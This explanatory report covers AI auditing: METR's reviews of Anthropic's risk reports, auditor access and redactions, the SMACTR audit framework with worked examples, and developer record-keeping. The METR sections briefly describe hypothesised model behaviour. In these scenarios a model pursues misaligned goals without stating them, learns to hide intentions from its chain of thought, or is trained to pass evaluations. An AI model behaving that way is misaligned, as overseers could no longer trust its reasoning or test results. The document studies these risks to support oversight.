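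The White House accord may bring outside auditors into five more companies by the end of December. Its signatories have promised to hire auditors but not to give them any particular kind of access.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, with increasing access, so these reviews are a good test of how much an auditor can learn from documents. The first review concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

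METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what the reviewers received. Anthropic gave them an unredacted draft of its report on 20 August, and soon afterwards a draft of a parallel review by one of its own teams. It also gave them sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

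Much of the rest came from an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain briefly. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally. A third was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought.

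Whether a developer punishes a model for writing down bad intentions matters because the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

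METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses, so that it could check those responses against what staff knew. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview could have covered only part of the checklist. METR was also unable to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

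METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but had three significant disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning. The most important was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned goals without putting them into words, so that neither the chain of thought nor Anthropic's tests would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. Those limits are less reassuring for today's models, which can often do a day's work, whereas Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes.

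The redactions were small. Anthropic removed details about its training data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations and the state of its internal research, citing misuse risks and commercial sensitivity. METR thought the redactions were justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the public text. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers can see only the questions.

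Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. That classification seems right, because much of the review relied on the company's own statements.

### METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and found the evidence generally clear. METR's review in May was more critical. Anthropic's February risk report had included a section on automated research (AI systems taking over the work of improving AI), and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size and wording, and because people are bad at estimating such things. The report also summarised internal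 tests and monitoring, but METR had seen some of this evidence only through other work with Anthropic.

For its next project, METR had much more direct access to the original data. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The first estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and the second checked what Anthropic had written on the subject in August.

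According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR's list of the data it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing use for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

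*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

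The review of the August report is the clearest example of what an auditor gains by reading an unredacted document. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2.

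METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions were much heavier than in 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had best informed METR's conclusions about acceleration. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

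METR's work only partly matched AAL-2. METR had several months, records of computing use and the range of interviews expected at that level. However, an AAL-2 auditor would also have rerun some of Anthropic's evaluations on the unreleased models, which METR did not do. Brundage and colleagues expect access to models and access to the organisation to increase together, but METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's data without having access to its newest models.

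### Can documents stand in for direct access?

A developer willing to open its files might reasonably question whether an auditor needs its models at all. The METR reviews give this objection some support. METR could not have learned from testing how fast Anthropic was improving its models, because that depends on past scores, dates and computing use. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in the assessment was the date each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. METR could get this only from the company.

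The mistaken checklist answer in 2025 is the best evidence for the opposing view. Anthropic apparently gave it in good faith and corrected it when METR asked for details. An auditor who had accepted the first answer would have put too much trust in the model's chain of thought, and therefore in every conclusion that depended on reading it. METR found the error by asking, not by inspecting the training process, and had to take the corrected answer largely on trust too.

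The problem there was partly the kind of document. The checklist answers were statements Anthropic wrote for the auditor, after the fact, about something its staff had not fully checked. The 2026 data consisted largely of records Anthropic had made in the course of its own work, and METR could analyse them itself and disagree with the company's reading. METR would have found it much harder to reach the figure of 1.97 from a signed statement that research had not yet doubled in speed.

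Original records can also mislead. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores, using its own version of the index, and METR had no independent scores for the unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An outsider could help decide between these explanations by rerunning a sample of the tests on the old and new models.

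Auditors can largely rely on records instead of direct access to establish what a company did, provided they see the originals and can check a sample. Records are much weaker evidence of what a model could do. For example, METR raised the concern that Opus 4 might pursue a goal it never puts into words. Anthropic itself may not have noticed such behaviour, in which case its files would contain no evidence of it.

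### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers give two main reasons for limiting access: some information is commercially sensitive, and some could help malicious actors. Anthropic cites both in explaining why it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. A competitor who learned which training methods had worked could avoid months of failed experiments. Auditors who work for several developers could also pass such knowledge from one to another, even by accident.

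Anthropic's version of this argument also involves safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models responsibly, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In comments that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he argued that the details could show other laboratories how to progress faster. If rapid progress is dangerous, a warning that included those details could increase the danger. But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material it applies to.

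The second reason is security. An auditor with a copy of a company's secrets is one more target for thieves, and usually a smaller and less well-defended one. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

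These incidents are a good reason to control how auditors handle secrets, but a weaker reason to refuse them access, because developers' own defences also fail. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An auditor who examines a company's security may find weaknesses before thieves exploit them.

### Ways to give auditors access safely

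One answer is tiered access, in which a company shows its most sensitive information only to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or has different auditors examine different parts of the operation. Access can also increase with the system's risk and the level of assurance the audit aims for. The drawback is that no single auditor may see enough to notice inconsistencies in the company's account. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, and that person would probably need the widest access.

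A company can also keep the material on its own premises or equipment. Firms considering a merger already use clean rooms, isolated physical or digital spaces where a small team can study the other firm's confidential information. METR's staff at Anthropic, who have desks and company equipment there, work under a similar arrangement. Keeping the material in-house reduces the risk of a leak from the auditor's own systems, but it could let the company watch what the auditors do. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that prevent the auditee from observing or influencing the tests. A developer that saw the tests could train its next model to pass them, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluation data.

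Software may eventually let an auditor test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the test. The organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a protected area inside a chip. So far they have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

Time limits are a simpler restriction. An auditor who has access for six weeks and then returns the equipment has less opportunity to lose confidential material. But Brundage and colleagues think that shortages of time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous assessment, and an auditor in a hurry is more likely to accept a written answer without following it up. Limiting how long the auditor may keep confidential material would give much of the same protection and interfere less with the audit.

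The last option is to let auditors see the evidence and redact the public report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The value of the public version depends on who checks the redactions. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions' scope, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and the company. Readers lose little if they know that the auditor saw the missing passages and found them immaterial. In November 2026 the missing evidence was central, so a similar procedure left readers with much less information to judge by.

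Public officials could be allowed to read material that is withheld from the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary. The Illinois Act will not provide this access by itself, because developers must send the Attorney General the redacted copy.

Companies may also refuse a request. Accountants modify or withhold their opinion when they cannot get enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors likewise draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. To draw that inference, an auditor needs a record of what they asked for, when they asked and what the company replied.

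## The SMACTR framework, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR so that every stage of an internal audit produces documents for the next stage. The name stands for Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is any document or other piece of evidence.

To illustrate the framework, Raji and colleagues invented Company X, a consultancy that builds AI systems for clients. The company has adopted five principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

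| Stage | Question | Documents and who writes them | What the next stage takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What is the system for, and whom might it harm? | Product team: product requirements document, statement of AI principles. Auditors: social impact assessment, ethical review of the use case | Intended uses and possible harms |
| Mapping | Who built the system, how does it fit together, and how could it fail? | Auditors: stakeholder map and contact list, interview transcripts or a fieldwork report, review of existing records. Auditors with the product team's help: first failure modes and effects analysis. No stated author: maps of the development process and the engineering system | A ranked list of possible failures, and the people to ask for records |
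| Artifact Collection | Did the team keep the records it should have kept? | Auditors: audit checklist. Product team: datasheets, model cards, design documents | Known weaknesses in the data and model, and gaps in the records |
| Testing | Does the system fail in the ways people feared? | Auditors: test results, ethical risk analysis chart | Risks rated high, mid or low |
| Reflection | What should change, and should the product launch? | Auditors: final risk analysis, summary report. Both: remediation plan. Compiled from both teams' documents: algorithmic design history file | Management uses the report and plan to decide on the launch |

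### Scoping

Auditors start with the product requirements document, which describes what the product should do, and the company's statement of its principles. They list the system's intended uses and look for similar systems elsewhere in the company, at competitors or in related industries. They barely interact with the system itself at this stage.

They then write a social impact assessment and an ethical review. The assessment describes how the system could change people's lives, including their health, communities, property and rights, and rates how severe any harm would be in that setting. It informs the ethical review, which compares the proposed use with the company's principles.

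Raji and colleagues want an internal ethics board to carry out this review and record its views. Developers may not notice their own assumptions, so the review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. Reviewers can also revisit their first assessment and ask whether they might come to regret it.

For the photo booth, the auditors expect nothing worse than dissatisfied customers, some of whom the booth might exclude.

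### Mapping and failure modes and effects analysis

During mapping, the auditors record who worked on the system and in what role, so that later investigators know whom to ask. They also review existing records, including those for earlier versions, and interview people close to the development. They still do no testing at this stage.

The interviews are useful because individually sensible decisions can combine badly. One engineer may have had good reasons for choosing the dataset, and another for choosing the model, without either knowing how the choices would interact. Raji and colleagues also want auditors to ask what the team's metrics leave out.

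At this stage the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering for finding foreseeable failures in a design. It works roughly as follows:

1. Collect known problems from published research, technical documents and the people who built the system.
2. Go through the system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow from it.
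3. Rank the failures, so that the team knows which to test for or prevent first.
4. Update the ranking as test results come in.

Engineers had long used FMEA for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied it to ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

They do not give a formula for the ranking, but later medical writers do. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted SMACTR for healthcare and rank failures by a risk priority number. This combines the severity of a failure, how often it is likely to occur, and how well existing checks would detect it before it did harm. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* has a worked example, which includes three causes of a wrong prediction by a medical AI system:

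| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection (higher is harder to detect) | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column is the product of the other three. The non-robust model ranks first mainly because its errors are hard to detect.

Liu and colleagues warn that the number is useful only for ranking, not for measuring safety, and advise against setting an arbitrary cut-off for acceptable risk. In their example audit of a model that detects hip fractures, the auditor scored severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Multiplying the two scores would give 4 both for a catastrophic failure that happens twice a year and for a minor one that happens several times a day. Anyone reading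 an FMEA should therefore look at the severity scores separately.

In the photo booth's FMEA, the auditors find that the booth may fail autistic customers whose expressions differ from those the model is built to detect, people from cultures with other norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious photograph. The auditors can then look for these specific failures in the data and test for them.

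### Artifact collection

Next, the auditors use a checklist to check whether the product team kept the records it should have. These include datasheets, which describe the data, and model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and performance. The team may also have architecture diagrams, design reviews and notes on how earlier work went.

Checklists are easy to fill in without thinking. Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed ethical risks, rather than asking yes/no questions about whether they did.

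The auditors see from the smile detector's model card that someone might misuse the system by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, a public set of 202,599 face images that Company X used to build the detector. In the images, 58.1% of the people are female and 77.8% are 45 or younger.

Raji and colleagues also give figures for skin tone, but they swap the labels. They report 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned faces, while their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The mistake would matter in a real audit because one proposed remedy is to add faces from underrepresented groups. An engineer who trusted the printed figures would add lighter-skinned faces to a dataset that already consists mostly of them.

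A checklist would not catch this error because it only establishes that the datasheet exists. An auditor would have to trace the figures back to their source. Merler and colleagues add that researchers classified skin tone differently across datasets, so the datasheet should also include the classification method.

### Testing and the ethical risk chart

The auditors now test the system, starting with the failures that ranked highest in the FMEA. In adversarial testing, they choose inputs they think will make it fail. For the smile detector, they might take a photograph that triggers the camera, change one feature of the face, and see whether the camera still responds.

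In the example, the detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which puts the company's fairness principle at risk. The auditors also list a privacy risk, because the booth handles images of faces, which are biometric data. The booth is hypothetical, so there are no test scores to examine.

The auditors put these results into the ethical risk analysis chart, where they rate each risk high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in adversarial testing, and severity from the social impact assessment and interviews. Failures that are both likely and dangerous get the highest priority. Raji and colleagues do not specify how to rate a failure that is likely but mild, or rare but deadly, so two careful auditors could produce different charts from the same results.

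Adversarial testing is also a poor way to estimate the likelihood of failure. If the booth fails on 30 of 100 images chosen to confuse it, it will not necessarily fail for 30% of customers. To estimate that rate, the auditors would also need to test it on a representative sample of customers.

### Reflection, the design history file and the summary report

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles they started from and finish the risk analysis. They then work with the engineers on a remediation plan that explains which risks the team can reduce and how.

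For the photo booth, the plan could include retraining the model on more diverse faces. The company could also treat a smile as a good pose for a photograph, not as a sign of how the customer feels. The smile trigger could stay off until the customer gives permission on the screen, and a notice could explain how the company stores images. Raji and colleagues think Company X could then confidently approve the project. Leaving the trigger off by default may help as much as retraining, because customers whose smiles the model misses could presumably take the picture another way.

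The documents from all five stages go into the algorithmic design history file, which Raji and colleagues adapted from the design history file for medical devices. The file should contain, or point to, everything needed to reconstruct the key decisions and events in the system's development. It should also show that the company followed its principles and that the product's benefits outweigh its risks.

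These two purposes can conflict. A team trying to show that it followed its principles has a reason to leave out a failed test or a colleague's objection. The file should include records of these, because someone reconstructing a decision may need them.

The auditors write the summary report from the file. They use both numbers and judgement to compare their findings with the company's ethical objectives and the engineering requirements based on them. For the photo booth, they might find the test results in the file that relate to the fairness principle, then report which groups the detector worked poorly for and what the team agreed to do about it.

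Raji and colleagues are less clear about how long the report should be. They call it a "distillation and summary" of the file, but they also want it to collect all the key documents in one place. A short report with references to the file would probably serve both aims. Their published templates for the photo booth do not show how long it should be, because they leave out the history file, summary report, test results and interview transcripts.

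### The child-abuse screening tool

Company X's auditors would use the same stages and documents for the child-abuse tool, but they would find much more serious risks. During scoping, they would recognise that an ineffective model could contribute to a child's death or a family's separation. There are also many more ways to design such a tool and fit it into a child protection agency's work.

The FMEA has two main entries. If the tool wrongly flags families, it could overwhelm staff and lead to the separation of families that might have recovered. If it misses a case, a child who could have been rescued may be injured or killed. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Raji and colleagues argue that deciding which to reduce is a question of values, which the organisation can't answer without stating what it values. The auditors therefore need a record of who made the choice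 and why.

In the testing stage, the auditors run the model on varied profiles to see whether it has learned biased associations with race or social class. The tool also uses sensitive data about children, which threatens the privacy principle.

For the photo booth, reflection led to a list of repairs. For this tool, Raji and colleagues expect that the company may pause or cancel the project. Before continuing, it would have to look further into the ethics of the use and ask whether its team can carry out the remediation plan. But the paper gives no rule for when to cancel, and Company X has a client waiting for a product. If management goes ahead anyway, the documents will at least show what it knew at the time.

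### The medical version

The most detailed adaptation is the one by Liu and colleagues, with the following main changes:

- **Scoping:** A statement of intended use and a statement of intended impact take the place of the ethical review and social impact assessment. Liu and colleagues reason that medical AI projects already share the aim of improving health.
- **Mapping:** The auditors map the clinical task as well as the AI system, including what happens to a patient before and after the model gives its result.
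- **Artifact collection:** The auditors add a diagram of how data reach the model, along with earlier evaluations of it.
- **Testing:** The auditors review the model's individual errors for patterns and compare its performance across subgroups of patients, in addition to adversarial testing.
- **Reflection:** The auditors plan the next audit before finishing the current one.

They also divide the work between developers and users. A hospital that buys a model can't retrain it, but it can have a doctor check the results, stop using the model for certain patients or withdraw it. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) criticises SMACTR for being only for internal audits and covering only one phase of the life-cycle. The medical version partly answers this criticism, because hospital staff could follow it long after the developer has finished.

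They would not need the developer's full access either. According to Liu and colleagues, an auditor can get most of the benefit of white-box access by running new cases through the model and studying the outputs. Liu and colleagues consider the complete training data a low priority, since a model may make almost no errors on it and still perform badly in a hospital. A datasheet can show which kinds of patients were scarce in the data.

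### A hip-fracture model

At least one published study has tested a modified version of SMACTR on a real model. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) examined a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia.

They first compared it with five radiologists on 400 other X-rays from the same hospital, half of which showed fractures. The model scored 0.994 on a scale where 1 means it separates fractures from healthy hips perfectly, while the radiologists scored 0.969. Someone who read only this result might have thought the model was ready for use.

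They then tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. It still ranked the images well by how likely they were to show a fracture, with a score of 0.980. But the model reports a fracture only when its output passes a set threshold, and the Adelaide threshold was too high for the Stanford images. The share of fractures it detected fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged would make it unusable there. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the share to 97.4% but also caused more false alarms. Because they chose the new threshold after seeing the Stanford results, it would need checking on new images.

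The audit found a different problem. A radiologist looked at every error the model had made on the 400 Adelaide images and noticed that abnormal bones and joints came up unusually often. The team went back through the images and found six such cases, some with Paget's disease, which alters the structure of bone. The model had got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture of a kind that doctors normally see easily.

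The audit found three errors in six cases, which is far too few cases for a reliable error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this and explain that the audit was a search for possible problems, not a statistical test. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring cases with deformed bones and, if the problem proves real, excluding them from the model's intended use. The team could not check whether the model worked equally well for different racial and ethnic groups because the hospital data did not record race or ethnicity.

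The trial is good evidence that reviewing errors one by one can reveal weaknesses hidden by an excellent average score, but it is weaker evidence for SMACTR as a whole. The test at a second hospital revealed the most serious problem, the threshold, but that test was separate from the audit, and a careful developer might run it anyway. The audit also took place before any clinical use, so it could not show whether a hospital would act on the findings.

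The auditor was not independent either. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the audit, had helped to develop the model, so the audit would not meet even the looser requirement that auditors be separate from the engineering team. However, the team published its audit documents, including the full FMEA, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

### Missing documents and missing thresholds

A company that wants to use SMACTR will probably find that some of the required documents do not exist. Raji and colleagues treat better documentation as part of the remedy for future projects, but for the current audit they allow documents written after the fact. These are weak evidence about the past. They can also make the checklist misleading, because a datasheet written last week gets the same tick as one written before training began. Auditors could avoid this by adding each document's date and author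 to the checklist, and by reporting the original gap even after somebody has filled it.

The framework also lacks a threshold for acceptable differences between groups. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups. They point out that safety engineers usually define a level of tolerable risk, and suggest that similar standards could be developed for ethics. But they do not propose a figure, and the photo booth's remediation plan does not include one. Without a threshold, Company X could add a few hundred faces, retrain the model and declare the problem solved.

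Liu and colleagues recommend "hard stop" thresholds for systems in use. Everyone involved agrees in advance on a minimum level of performance, and they immediately withdraw a system that falls below it. Hard stops are compatible with Liu and colleagues' warning about risk priority numbers because they depend on measured performance, not subjective scores. A company could do the same before launch by writing the threshold into the requirements during scoping, before anyone knows the test results. Larkfield had done this by promising to meet the four-fifths rule, so its auditor could record a clear nonconformity.

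Benbouzid and colleagues raise a deeper objection that a threshold would not answer. They doubt that a company can discover whether a system is ethical by auditing it against principles the company chose. Company X could satisfy all five of its principles and still build something that many people would consider wrong. The ethical review is the framework's best protection against this, provided the outside reviewers are free to reject the principles as well as apply them. Benbouzid and colleagues also discuss having developers write a structured argument, much like a safety case, for why their system is good enough to use. The auditor can then challenge the argument's assumptions as well as its evidence.

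### Choosing what to audit

Raji and colleagues wrote the framework for people who have already decided that a system needs an audit. They call choosing which systems to audit equally important but leave it out because it depends on the industry, the organisation and the audit team's resources. They allow for a lighter version of the process where a full one seems excessive.

Most internal audit departments outside heavily regulated industries choose what to audit by risk. They ask product teams what could go wrong and audit the areas with the most serious answers. This can miss problems in systems like the photo booth, which a busy audit team would probably have put at the bottom of the list without ever learning that it might exclude autistic customers.

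A company could compromise by doing the scoping stage and a short FMEA for every system, and going on to the later stages only if these reveal a serious or poorly understood risk. It would also need to record why it stopped, so that people could later distinguish a system the auditors had judged safe from one they had never looked at.

### Fast development and changes after launch

SMACTR borrows from industries such as aerospace, where teams write detailed requirements and check their work against them. AI developers more often use agile methods, building a product in short cycles and changing the plan as they go. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes auditing harder and mention that internal auditors are studying how to use agile methods in their own work, but do not adapt the five stages to short cycles. A team that releases a new version every two weeks could not repeat all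 the interviews and reviews each time.

Later writers have proposed ways to spread the work out. Benbouzid and colleagues want developers to specify each phase before they start it, document it as they work, and decide at critical points whether to go on, with reasons for the decision and a named owner for each step. Nemteanu and colleagues (2026) propose SAFE-AI, which adds checklists and automatic review triggers to the short cycles that many small companies already use. The team would not have to remember to ask for a review, but somebody would still have to decide which changes should trigger one.

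The same difficulty continues after launch. Raji and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of products already in use and updating the FMEA with the results. Their diagram also ends with three steps after the audit: deciding whether to launch, designing repairs, and tracking whether the team makes them. But they do not set a date for a new audit or say which changes to the model would require one. If Company X retrained the smile detector six months later, the summary report would describe a model that the booths no longer used.

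Planning the next audit in advance, as Liu and colleagues recommend, would partly solve this. They also want auditors to collect records of what changed between versions. *AuditMAI* (2024) is a proposal for continuous auditing. The auditor first describes the system's data flows and components, then sets up a single view that collects evidence from all of them. After that, repeating an audit should take less work than starting again with interviews and a blank checklist.

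Monitoring can also improve the FMEA. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began developing and deploying its own algorithms in 2019 and started its main monitoring effort in the spring of 2024, with a plan for each algorithm. The group uses monitoring results to correct its estimates of how likely a harmful event is and how well its safeguards work, which are partly guesswork before launch. Company X could similarly count how often customers turn off the smile trigger or retake their pictures, and replace the likelihood score in its FMEA with a measured rate.

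## Records a developer should keep at each stage

Auditors using SMACTR start from whatever records the product team has kept. Gomez and colleagues instead list the evidence an auditor would want before giving reasonable assurance about a frontier developer, with a sample control test for each item.

| Stage | Record | What it contains | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Safety framework | Capability limits and the safeguards each level requires | Find a documented case where the framework stopped or changed a decision |
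| | Board and risk committee minutes | Unredacted discussions of AI risk | Look for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern |
| | Risk appetite statement | Numerical limits on acceptable risk | Compare release decisions with the limits |
| Data collection | Lineage and provenance records | The origin of the training data and every change to it | Trace a worrying output back to its source |
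| | Privacy impact assessments | The legal grounds for using personal data | Check that the company met the deadlines for erasure requests |
| | Filtering logs | Filter rules and the amount removed | Confirm that the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
| Development | Saved model weights | Copies from set points in training | Compare cryptographic fingerprints of the evaluated and deployed models |
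| | Change logs | The history of code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| | Bias test reports | Interim results for different groups | Check that the team dealt with problems before release |
| Testing | Red-team reports | The attacks tried and the model's responses | Check that repairs address the cause as well as the particular prompts |
| | Dangerous capability evaluations | Scores and detailed results | Confirm that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities |
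| Deployment | Access and security logs | Queries, patterns of use, security events | Investigate attacks that the company blocked |
| | Incident reports | Misuse and failures, with causes and repairs | Check that each incident led to a suitable change |

An auditor needs to know whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether they do follow it. Gomez and colleagues call these design effectiveness and operational effectiveness. Suppose Larkfield requires every version of its shortlisting tool to pass a bias test before release. The design is weak if the rule exempts urgent fixes. To check whether people follow the rule, an auditor could pick ten releases and compare the date of each with the date of its test.

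### Planning

A developer can easily write a safety framework and then ignore it, so the suggested test is to look for a decision the framework changed. A developer whose models never came near the framework's limits may have followed it and still have no such decision. Board minutes help because they can show whether anyone raised a concern and whether the developer released the model without answering it.

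Gomez and colleagues concentrate on governance and leave out the more ordinary records of what a product is for. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) includes these in a catalogue of traces of AI systems that criminal investigators can use. Examples are the problem statement, requirements, feasibility studies and risk assessments. An auditor can trace a requirement to a test result and then to a release approval.

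The version history matters as much as the final text. If Larkfield lowered a target the day after failing a test, its current requirements document and test report would agree, and the auditor would discover the change only by looking at earlier versions.

### Data collection and datasheets

The usual format for describing data is the datasheet. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components. Its seven groups of questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution, and maintenance.

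People write datasheets, but the software that moves and transforms the data generates most of the lineage records, so an auditor can check one against the other. If Larkfield's datasheet describes 40,000 CVs from 2019 to 2023, the auditor can count the files and look at their dates.

Tracing a worrying output back to its source is harder, especially for a large language model, whose answers seldom come from a single document. Tracing works best when the model repeats a passage word for word. Filters are easier to test because the auditor can add a hundred known harmful documents to a sample, run the filter and count how many get through.

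If nobody wrote a datasheet, other traces may survive. Staeves and colleagues mention negotiations with data brokers, payments, and access logs on the seller's server. Some of these are outside the developer's control, so it cannot alter or delete them. But auditors usually have to ask a data broker to cooperate, whereas police can often compel it to.

### Development and model cards

The fingerprint test deals with a problem that Larkfield's auditor met, when the test report covered version 1.3 and customers were using version 1.4. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The test has three steps:

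1. When safety testing begins, the team calculates the hash of the model's weights and writes it in the test report.
2. The auditor calculates the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use, or watches an engineer do it.
3. The auditor compares the two strings.

If the strings differ, the company has deployed a different file from the one it tested. There may be a legitimate reason, since engineers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, but the company should then have tested the compressed version too.

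If the hashes match, the weights are the same, though other parts of the system may differ. If Larkfield had changed only the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, versions 1.3 and 1.4 would have identical weights but different selection rates. The auditor should therefore also compare hashes of the settings, filters and standing instructions, and read the change log for the period between the two versions.

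Developers summarise the finished model in a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed this format in 2018, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The factors include demographic groups, and the analyses should give results for each group and for combinations of groups. An auditor can rerun one of these analyses on the version the card names, or compare the intended uses with how customers use the model.

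### The 2026 NIST templates

Datasheets and model cards are still in use, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to standardise their contents. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers one template for datasets and one for models. Both have fields for identification, intended use, usage rights, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The dataset template adds a field for composition and provenance, and the model template adds one for design and training.

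The draft requires only the field that identifies the dataset or model. It recommends the governance field and, for datasets, the composition and provenance fields, and leaves everything else optional. A developer could therefore conform to the basic model template with a document that gives a name and version number but no test results.

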